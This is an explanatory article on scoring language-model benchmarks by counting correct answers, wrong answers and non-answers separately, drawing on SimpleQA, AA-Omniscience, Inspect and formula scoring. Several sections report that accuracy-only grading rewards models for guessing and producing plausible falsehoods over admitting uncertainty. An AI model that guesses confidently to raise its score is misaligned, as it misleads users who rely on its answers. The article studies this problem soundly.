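# Scoring correct, incorrect and non-answer outcomes separately in multiple-choice evaluations of language models

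## How a multiple-choice answer becomes a score

A multiple-choice evaluation tests a language model on a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, and compares the model's choices with an answer key. The usual result is a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. The format is popular because it is simple and a program can do the marking.

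Accuracy scores both a wrong answer and a non-answer as zero, although a wrong answer may do far more harm to someone relying on the model. The alternative is to count correct, incorrect and non-answer outcomes separately.

An item is one test question with its answer options. One option is correct, and the wrong ones are called distractors. The option count, k, is the number of substantive options, which excludes any "I don't know" option.

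### One item from prompt to score

*Solvers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, includes an example question on abstract algebra from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects. The question asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q. Roughly, the degree is the number of independent terms needed to write every number that arithmetic can build from fractions and those three roots. The options are 0, 4, 2 and 6. Since √18 equals 3√2, it adds nothing new, and the answer is 4. The option count is four, and the distractors, or incorrect options, are 0, 2 and 6.

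Inspect stores the item as a question, four unlettered choices and the key, B, which it calls the target. It adds the letters when it presents the item to the model. It can also shuffle the choices, and it then changes the key to match. The prompt may include an instruction on how to format the reply, such as ending it with "ANSWER:" and a letter.

Suppose the model works through the algebra and finishes with "ANSWER: B". A scoring program searches the text for "ANSWER:" and extracts the letter after it. The letter matches the answer key, so the program records the item as correct, worth 1 point. If the model had answered C, the program would have recorded the item as incorrect, worth 0.

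Suppose the model writes only that it cannot determine the degree. The program finds no letter to extract. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's scorer for this reply format then returns "incorrect", with a note that the response format was invalid, or that there was no response if the reply was empty. Either way the item adds 0.0 to the accuracy, so the difference between a wrong letter and a missing one appears in the log but not in the headline figure.

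Other scoring programs follow the same policy but try more ways to find an answer first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that reason about sound, uses a program that looks for a tagged answer, compares the tagged text with the wording of the options, and then tries to extract a letter. If these steps fail, the program records the response as unanswered and marks it incorrect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) also marks a response incorrect when no clear answer is found. A manual check of 200 responses in that study found that the extraction was correct for 98.5% of them. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a second language model to find the answer when pattern matching fails.

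*ABCD* (2026) found that, for most models, about 98% of outputs on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with options lettered as far as J, followed the requested format. For two DeepSeek models, the main search pattern found an answer in only about 70 to 80% of outputs. Scoring programs differ in how they handle the rest. The standard MMLU-Pro code, as a last resort, takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone in the text. Under that rule, the reply "I don't know" would count as a choice of option I, because the pronoun "I" is a capital letter standing alone.

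Another scoring method needs no extraction. The evaluator adds a prefix such as "Answer:" to the prompt, reads the probability that the model assigns to each option, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes this as the conventional approach. Because it always selects an option, it cannot record a non-answer, whatever the model would have written in a free reply. The same paper found that results for models that write out their reasoning depended strongly on the extraction rule.

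### Three counts behind one accuracy

After the last item the evaluator has a pile of scored responses. Let N be the number of items, C the number of correct outcomes, I the number of incorrect ones and U the number of non-answers. A non-answer is any response that commits to none of the substantive options, whether the model says it does not know, declines to help or produces text from which the program cannot extract a choice. Every item falls under exactly one count, so

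C + I + U = N, and accuracy = C / N.

Accuracy depends only on C and N, so the score is the same however the remaining outcomes are split between wrong answers (I) and non-answers (U).

Readers usually judge accuracy against the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from uniform random guessing on every item. For items with k options it is 1/k, or 25% with four options and 10% with ten. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 four-option questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34% on it, while people who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%. The non-experts' score is only nine points above chance. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard items, random guessing would yield about 50 correct answers.

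The following invented results come from two models that took the same test of 100 four-option items.

| Model | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Non-answers (U) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% |

Model A and Model B would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, even though Model A gave 40 wrong answers and Model B gave 5. That difference matters to someone who acts on the answers without checking them, but not to someone for whom a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one. The table doesn't establish whether a wrong answer is worse than a missing one, but readers who see only accuracy can't tell that the choice between the models depends on this.

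Model B could also break the tie without learning anything, by picking an option at random on each of its 35 unanswered items. On average, it would get about 9 right and 26 wrong, raising its accuracy from 60% to about 69% and its wrong answers from 5 to about 31. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as a short theorem. When a grader awards 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one guess always has some chance of being correct.

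### Where three-way scoring comes from

Accuracy gives one point for each right answer and nothing for anything else. In education this rule is called number-right scoring, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) traces it to work by Kelly in 1916. As multiple-choice tests spread, critics objected that examinees could earn points by guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the remedy, which is to subtract the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1 from the number of right answers, where k is the number of options per item. Omitted items don't affect the score. In Frary's example, an examinee who gets 25 of 50 five-option items right, gets 12 wrong and omits 13 scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. Applied to the invented table, the formula gives Model A 46.7 points and Model B 58.3.

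Frary reports that research on human examinees generally found both the benefits and the harms of the formula to be minimal. The SAT, the American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer (Los Angeles Times, *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*, 2014). The formula prescribes this deduction for questions with five options. The College Board (2014), which runs the test, announced that it would replace the deduction with "rights-only scoring", starting with the redesigned exam of spring 2016. Most benchmarks for language models also use rights-only scoring.

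Engineers arrived at a similar three-way division in their work on classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of several classes. A classifier with a reject option may decline to assign one. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described performance as a tradeoff between error rate and rejection rate, and derived an optimal rule for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version now in common use, in which the classifier receives a fixed penalty for declining that is smaller than the penalty for a mistake. Declining is then worthwhile when the expected penalty for assigning a class exceeds the penalty for declining. This approach starts from how bad a mistake is, whereas the school formula starts from the points that blind guessing is expected to earn.

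SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, is a prominent use of three outcomes for language models. The model has to supply the answer itself, so it is not a multiple-choice test. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a language model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Any contradiction, even a hedged one, makes it incorrect. For example, a reply is incorrect if it names the right footballer but adds that another may also have scored. A response that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, such as advice to look the matter up online, counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two.

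Their results included a real pair much like the invented one. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and o1-mini 8.1%. But GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 90.5% and left 0.9% unattempted, while o1-mini was wrong on 63.4% and left 28.5% unattempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a wider gap in SimpleQA error rates between two later models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong on 75%, against 26%. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%.

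Those figures come from open questions, where models have no list of answers to pick from. Guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions, but models still differ in how readily they decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 models an explicit option to abstain and penalized wrong answers. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open-weight model, often did. Models also abstained more on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, than on two easier benchmarks.

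### How leading benchmarks treat a non-answer

Despite this history, most influential benchmarks give no credit for a non-answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. The September 2025 preprint of their article, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists each benchmark's scoring method and whether it gives any credit for "I don't know."

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
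|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence to a reference answer | None |
| Omni-MATH | Equivalence to a reference answer | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Equivalence to a reference answer | None |
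| IFEval | Program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Software patch passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | Language model grades on a ten-point scale | Partial |

Five of the ten consist wholly or partly of multiple-choice items. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which appeared on both of the leaderboards that collect existing tests, work like ordinary exams. They offer substantive options but no "I don't know", and any response without a correct choice scores zero.

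WildBench, the one exception, uses real user requests instead of exam questions, and the credit it gives is small. Under its instructions, a response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods), gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that an honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer that is partly made up.

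Kalai and colleagues reviewed only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence from leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Less prominent tests sometimes give credit for abstaining. HELM, the large collection behind one of the four leaderboards, also includes a bias test, BBQ, in which "I don't know" is the keyed answer to many questions and earns full marks. But general practice has changed little since the review. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) finds that the dominant evaluation pipelines still give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, even where developers have begun to reward the three outcomes differently in training.

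## What the three counts show that accuracy does not

Raw counts depend on the length of the test, so evaluators usually convert them into ratios, four of which are common besides accuracy. The table shows these four for the invented Model A and Model B. Both answered 60 of 100 items correctly, but Model A gave 40 wrong answers and Model B gave 5.

| Ratio | Formula | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
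|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | (C + I) / N | Share of items that the model answered | 100% | 65% |
| Selective accuracy | C / (C + I) | Share of its answers that were right | 60% | 92.3% |
| Error rate | I / N | Share of all items with a wrong answer | 40% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | I / (I + U) | Wrong answers as a share of all items not answered correctly | 100% | 12.5% |

Two identities connect these ratios with accuracy:

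accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Model B answers 65% of the questions and gets 92.3% of those right, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Of the 40% it doesn't get right, 12.5% are incorrect answers and the rest are non-answers, which gives an error rate of 5%. Accuracy depends on both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right, so a low score can come from either. Since the three counts add up to N, the rest can be calculated from accuracy and any one of the four ratios, apart from edge cases such as a model with no correct answers.

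The term "hallucination rate" has no settled meaning. The table uses the definition from the company Artificial Analysis, which divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and non-answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate, which divides wrong answers by all items. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a hallucination rate of 26% by OpenAI's usage and 33% by the table's definition. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 99%.

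The word also suggests that the model made something up because it didn't know the answer, but a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test can just as well come from an algebra mistake.

### How each ratio misleads on its own

Four more invented models, again on 100 four-option items, show where the ratios break down.

| Behavior | C | I | U | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
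|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Answers one easy item | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything, with one slip | 99 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

A model that declines every item makes no errors, so its error rate and hallucination rate are both zero. A model that answers one easy item correctly and declines the other 99 also has perfect selective accuracy. Coverage, the share of items answered, is 0% for the first model and 1% for the second. But coverage doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that guesses randomly on every item has 100% coverage.

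The hallucination rate is uninformative when a model answers every item, as it must on a test that forces a choice. Every item the model doesn't get right is then one it got wrong, so a single mistake makes the rate 100%. A near-perfect model and a random guesser therefore get the same rate.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Model B correctly answers 30 of the 35 items it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 90 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 non-answers. It makes as many errors as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 12.5% to 50%, because the denominator, which counts wrong answers and non-answers, has fallen from 40 to 10.

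### Comparing selective accuracy between models

Selective accuracy can also make comparisons between two models misleading, because it scores each model only on the items it answered. A model that declines the hard items is scored on an easier set. Model B's 92.3% comes from 65 items, while Model A's 60% comes from all 100.

A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models answered. This requires the results for each item, not just the totals. Suppose they look like this:

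| | 65 items that both answered | 35 items that only Model A answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A correct | 50 (76.9%) | 10 (28.6%) |
| Model B correct | 60 (92.3%) | none answered |

On the common items, Model B leads by about 15 points instead of 32, so roughly half of its apparent advantage came from which items it answered. Model A scored 28.6% on the other 35, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the items that Model B declined were hard for Model A too.

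Comparing the models only on items that both answered measures the quality of their answers, but not how well Model B chose when to decline, because the comparison excludes every item Model B declined. If either model answers very few items, there may also be too few common items to support any conclusion, so evaluators should report the number of common items with the comparison.

### Fifteen models on statistics exams

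McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) recorded non-answers separately on real multiple-choice exams. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, is about statistical reasoning and is unrelated to the audio study of the same name mentioned earlier. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 73 items. Forty of the items come from a test of concepts for students finishing an introductory college course, 25 from a high-school exam and 8 from an exam for first-year doctoral students.

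Each model received one item at a time, with its options and any image, but without examples or memory of earlier items. To check the answer keys, the researchers reviewed every item that no more than one model had answered correctly, and they corrected two keys.

They sorted the responses into four categories instead of three. "No conclusion" means the model replied but gave no definite answer, most often because it could not interpret an image or lacked data from a previous question. "No response" means a blank caused by a technical error or a content filter. Both counted as wrong for accuracy. The table shows nine of the 15 models. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, with both kinds of non-answer counted under U.

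| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No conclusion | No response | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.7% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 81% | 76% |
| Claude 4 | 67.1% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 88% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67.1% | 26.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 72% | 79% |
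| Gemini 2.5 | 67.1% | 26.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 72% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 77% | 54% |
| Grok 2-vision | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 67% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 73% | 45% |

GPT-5 and Grok 2-vision had similar accuracy, with 49 and 46 of the 73 items right. But Grok 2-vision gave 23 wrong answers, while GPT-5 gave 7, reached no conclusion on 14 items and left 3 blank. A student relying on Grok 2-vision would have met more than three times as many wrong answers as one relying on GPT-5.

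In the table, Claude 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 each got 49 items right, but they got 16, 7, 19 and 19 wrong, respectively.

The models' ranking depends heavily on which ratio is used. GPT-5 shares eighth place among the 15 models by accuracy but has the highest selective accuracy. Grok 4.3 has the highest accuracy, but because it answered every question, it also has the worst possible hallucination rate.

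The selective accuracies do not show whether GPT-5 gives better answers than Grok 4.3, because the two models answered different sets of items. GPT-5 answered 56 items, and Grok 4.3 answered those and the other 17. GPT-5 got 49 of the 56 common items right. Grok 4.3 got between 40 and 56 of them right, depending on how many of the other 17 it got right, so the published totals are not enough to determine which model did better on the common items.

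Not all non-answers reflect caution about a hard question. Seven questions on the high-school exam needed a result from an earlier question that the models could not see, so "no conclusion" was the best possible reply. These questions can account for at most half of GPT-5's 14 inconclusive replies. Another 24 questions included images, which some models may have had trouble reading.

Gemini 2.0's coverage of 75% is almost the same as GPT-5's 77%, but 15 of Gemini's 18 non-answers were blanks. Its low coverage therefore mostly reflects technical errors and filters, and is weak evidence of how the model handles uncertainty.

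The sample is also small, so one item changes a score by 1.4 percentage points, and each model answered each item only once. The gap between 7 wrong answers and 23 is probably not due to chance, but a difference of two or three items could easily be.

### What happens when a cautious model has to guess

A model that often declines to answer may be able to answer fewer questions correctly than its rival, or it may be declining questions it would have answered correctly. To help separate these possibilities, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 free-response questions of SimpleQA, first without any instruction about guessing. They then repeated the questions, telling the models in the prompt that a non-answer would earn no credit and that they should make their best guess.

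| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but adding this short instruction to the prompt put GPT-5-mini ahead by 1.6 points. Both differences were statistically significant (P < 0.01). The original ranking therefore reflected a difference in how readily the models guessed.

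The figures also allow an estimate of how good the withheld answers were. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 63.2 − 1.5 = 61.7% of the questions. Its share of correct answers rose by 21.8 − 16.0 = 5.8 points. If its other answers did not change, the proportion of new answers that were right is

5.8 / 61.7 ≈ 9%.

This amounts to about 2,670 new answers, of which about 250 were right and 2,420 wrong. The assumption behind the estimate can't be exactly true, since a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. But the score of o4-mini, which had withheld few answers, changed by only 0.4 points between the two conditions. A change of that size in GPT-5-mini's score would put the estimate between about 9% and 10%.

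Of the answers that GPT-5-mini gave without the instruction, 43% were right. Guessing raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9 points, or nearly ten new wrong answers for each new right one. Its non-answers had therefore been mostly on questions that it would have got wrong.

On a multiple-choice test, a cautious model would lose more by declining to answer, because even a blind guess has a fair chance of being correct. At a 9% success rate, GPT-5-mini had to guess on about half of all the questions to make up its deficit of 4.6 points. If it had been choosing at random among four options, guessing on 18% of the questions would have been enough.

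Coverage can also vary between runs of what appears to be the same model. In OpenAI's 2025 results, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of SimpleQA questions, and in the 2026 experiment GPT-5-mini answered 37%. Selective accuracy hardly differed, at 46% and 43%, but accuracy fell from 22% to 16%, mainly because the model declined more often. A reader who saw only accuracy might think that the model had lost knowledge.

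### AA-Omniscience and its paired scores

AA-Omniscience, a prominent benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. Like SimpleQA, it is a free-response test, with factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. Its prompt instructed models to answer only if they were confident and stated that declining was better than being wrong.

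A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

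Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The original had 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted). This is the ratio I / (I + U) with partial answers added to the denominator. The page also gives a Net Score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

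In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led on accuracy (79%) and Net Score (67). These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

An earlier edition of the page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, used the original questions and showed an even more extreme case. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and models of that size hold relatively few facts. It probably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know, which on this test would be most of the questions.

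A lower hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are more reliable. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. By the second identity above, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. Leaving partial answers aside, selective accuracy was about 44% for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku, so a definite answer from either model was almost equally likely to be wrong. Haiku's advantage was that it gave far fewer answers when it lacked the correct one.

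The paired scores are most useful when one improves and the other worsens. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Much of that nine-point rise comes from the smaller denominator and a modest number of additional errors. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Correct and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 points, so the combined index did not change.

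A combined index can also hide extremes. Jackson and colleagues point out that when the benchmark appeared in 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models. They add that no real model came close to this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis now also counts the two scores separately in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy carries 10% of the total weight, and one minus the hallucination rate carries 5%. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points, as would a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

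## What counts as a non-answer

Non-answers, counted in U, arise for very different reasons, some unrelated to the model. Evaluators need to know what U contains before treating it as a sign of caution.

| Outcome | What happens | Mainly a fact about |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model replies that it doesn't know or can't determine the answer | The model |
| Refusal | The model declines to help with the question | The model, or a safety filter run by its provider |
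| No conclusion | The model reasons about the question but never settles on an option | The model, unless the item lacks something needed to answer it |
| Several options | The model picks two or more options where the item allows one | The model |
| Format failure | The scoring program can't extract a choice | Both |
| Empty or truncated output | The reply is blank or stops before the choice | Often the measurement, such as a length limit |
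| Equipment fault | A lost connection or a software bug prevents answering or scoring | The measurement |

Format failures are the hardest to classify. If a model writes "the second one" and the scoring program searches for a letter, the model has ignored the requested format, but a better program would have recovered its choice. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Where they could, they kept the stored responses and changed only the scoring rule, so any change in the score had to come from the measurement. When the prompt or length limit changes, the cause of a score change is harder to isolate because the model has to answer again.

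*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied non-answers can be. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and found no valid answer in 58. In 23 of these, the model contradicted itself, for instance by arguing that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then choosing Africa. Another 15 reached the limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) before giving an answer. Twelve did not engage with the listed options, and 2 attached the wrong letter to an option's text. The model declined to answer in only 6, either because it lacked the knowledge or for safety reasons.

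Abstentions and refusals together made up about a tenth of the non-answers, so U would have been poor evidence of caution for these models. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones allowed longer responses would probably produce a different mix.

### How models word an abstention

Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of research on abstention, define it as the refusal to answer a query. This is broad enough to include safety refusals, which an evaluator interested in a model's knowledge would count separately. Drawing on earlier work, they list five ways in which models word an abstention:

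- The model replies that it cannot assist.
- It disputes the question, for example by pointing out a false premise.
- It presents several perspectives without preferring one.
- It sees a risk in the question and answers cautiously, with a disclaimer.
- It gives no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty.

Only the last is plainly an "I don't know". The first is usually a refusal, and the third may look like a selection of several options. The fourth can contain a clear choice, which a scorer would miss if it treated every disclaimer as a non-answer.

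Wen and colleagues also describe partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Their formal model represents abstention as a number from 0 (the language model answers) to 1 (it fully abstains), with partial abstentions in between. Three-way scoring has no intermediate category, so the evaluator needs a rule for these cases. Under the definition of a non-answer, a response that commits to a single option is an answer, however hesitant its wording. SimpleQA's grading rules likewise count a hedged wrong answer as incorrect.

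Researchers detect abstentions with lists of key phrases, a second language model or human readers. A phrase list is easy to apply, but one that includes "can't be sure" would count a hesitant answer as an abstention. Wen and colleagues don't count responses that ignore or reframe the question as abstentions, because they regard them as failures to follow instructions. In a three-way count, such responses still belong in U if they give no option as the answer, but they aren't evidence that the model detected its own lack of knowledge.

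### The scoring policy in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its Inspect software counts a failure by the tested model against that model, but excludes an item from the calculation if the testing setup, including any second model that grades the answers, failed to score it.

Inspect has two labels for a model's failures. INCORRECT covers wrong and unusable answers, including those in the wrong format. NOANSWER means the model produced nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detected. Both are worth 0 and stay in the denominator, so the choice of label doesn't affect accuracy.

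UK AISI gives an example with four items:

| Item | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The scoring program raised an error | None | No |
| 4 | The grading model gave an unreadable verdict | Unscored | No |

Accuracy is 1/2, although the test had four items. Inspect reports two scored items and one unscored item, and logs the error separately. By default, a run stops at the first error, so this example applies only if the evaluator has changed that setting. If the model had instead returned an empty reply on item 4, that item would have counted as 0 and accuracy would have been 1/3.

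Inspect's standard multiple-choice scorer labels empty replies NOANSWER, but it marks a reply such as "I cannot determine the answer" INCORRECT and records an invalid response format as the reason. Counting NOANSWER labels therefore does not give U. To recover U, an evaluator has to count the recorded reasons as well as the labels, and then read the replies with an invalid format, because that reason covers both abstentions and badly formatted answers.

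Averaging repeated runs can erase the NOANSWER label. Evaluators often put each item to a model several times, and Inspect averages the results by default. Suppose a model answers one item correctly once and wrongly three times, and answers another correctly once and leaves it blank three times. Both items average 0.25, and the average doesn't show that the second had no wrong answers. Averaging can also hide an equipment failure that leaves a run unscored. One correct run and one unscored run average to 1, and Inspect then counts the item as scored. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a remedy, the frequency metric, which counts the labels from every run before any averaging.

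Software versions can also differ in how they treat a response. Until September 2026, Inspect marked a choice INCORRECT if the model had put the letter in bold type or mathematical notation, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*. The release that fixed this also added an option to treat a refusal as an error. In October, Inspect began recording OpenAI's blocks on questions about biological risks as responses stopped by a content filter instead of as failed samples. The version and settings may therefore determine whether a refusal counts in the denominator, so evaluators need to report both.

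### Faults that look like model failures

Inspect's policy works only if the software detects that the equipment has failed. Berriche and colleagues found several faults that looked like failures by the model.

The RedSage-Bench benchmark stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it reached a line break before an answer, and its outputs were empty. Removing the stop setting, allowing enough tokens and stripping out the reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

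Another benchmark, SecEval, limited responses to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for option letters, found a few accidental matches and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A near-zero score on a multiple-choice test is suspicious because random guessing usually does better.

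The prompt can also cause non-answers. CyberMetric showed models the desired answer format with a placeholder where the letter should go. Two of the ten models returned mostly empty responses, one copied the placeholder and another continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid responses once the researchers removed the placeholder.

Leaving every unreadable response out of the denominator can produce absurd results. CTI-Bench leaves them out in a task where models identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Gemma-4 gave two readable responses out of 1,000, and both were correct, so its reported score was 100%. With all 1,000 items in the denominator, it was 0.2%. The 100% is a selective accuracy at 0.2% coverage. Neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompt,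 settings and scoring.

A confirmed equipment fault is a reason to run the item again. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can remove the item from N and report how many items were lost. A response the model produced should stay in N, even if the program can't read it.

### Extracting a choice from free text

Published scoring programs differ in how they handle responses that don't follow the requested format. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) marks a response correct only if the extracted text contains exactly one option letter and it matches the key. *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter if there are several, and looks for an option's text if there are none. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, also search for letters and then for option text. They considered excluding responses in which the search found nothing, but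 marked them wrong because in practice those responses had not answered the question correctly.

*ABCD* picks an option at random if its program finds no answer, so U is always zero. On ten-option items, 20 unreadable responses would add about 2 to C and 18 to I, although the model had chosen none of those options.

Molfese and colleagues measured how much the extraction method matters. They compared three methods:

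- **Pattern search** tries 18 text patterns, such as "Answer: A", and takes the first match.
- **xFinder** is a language model trained to read a response and report the chosen option, or report that there is no valid answer. The researchers tested two versions, one small and one larger.
- **Option probabilities** ignore the written response and use the probability that the model assigns to each letter immediately after "Answer:".

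The eight models received the questions under four kinds of prompt. The table shows their average accuracy on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux.

| Prompt | Pattern search | xFinder | Option probabilities | Responses with no pattern match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 58.3% | 5.5% |
| Reason first, then answer | 57.6% | 60.3% | not applicable | 8.2% |
| Answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
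| Five worked examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 0.8% |

The three methods gave almost the same result when the prompt asked for a fixed format, but pattern search missed more answers when the models wrote free text before choosing. Reasoning first did not improve accuracy over the fixed format when scored with pattern search (57.6% against 57.7%), but raised it by 2.3 points when scored with xFinder.

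The effect was larger for some models. With reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.8% under pattern search and 44.9% under xFinder, while SmolLM2-1.7B scored 45.2% and 46.7%. The gap between the two models was 6.4 points under pattern search and 1.8 under xFinder, although both methods scored the same responses.

The researchers also measured how well each method agreed with the human readers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and here has a maximum of 100. With a fixed format, pattern search scored 97.9 and the larger xFinder 98.4. With reasoning first, their scores fell to 84.3 and 89.7. The human readers still agreed with one another at 97.0, so most responses were clear enough to a person.

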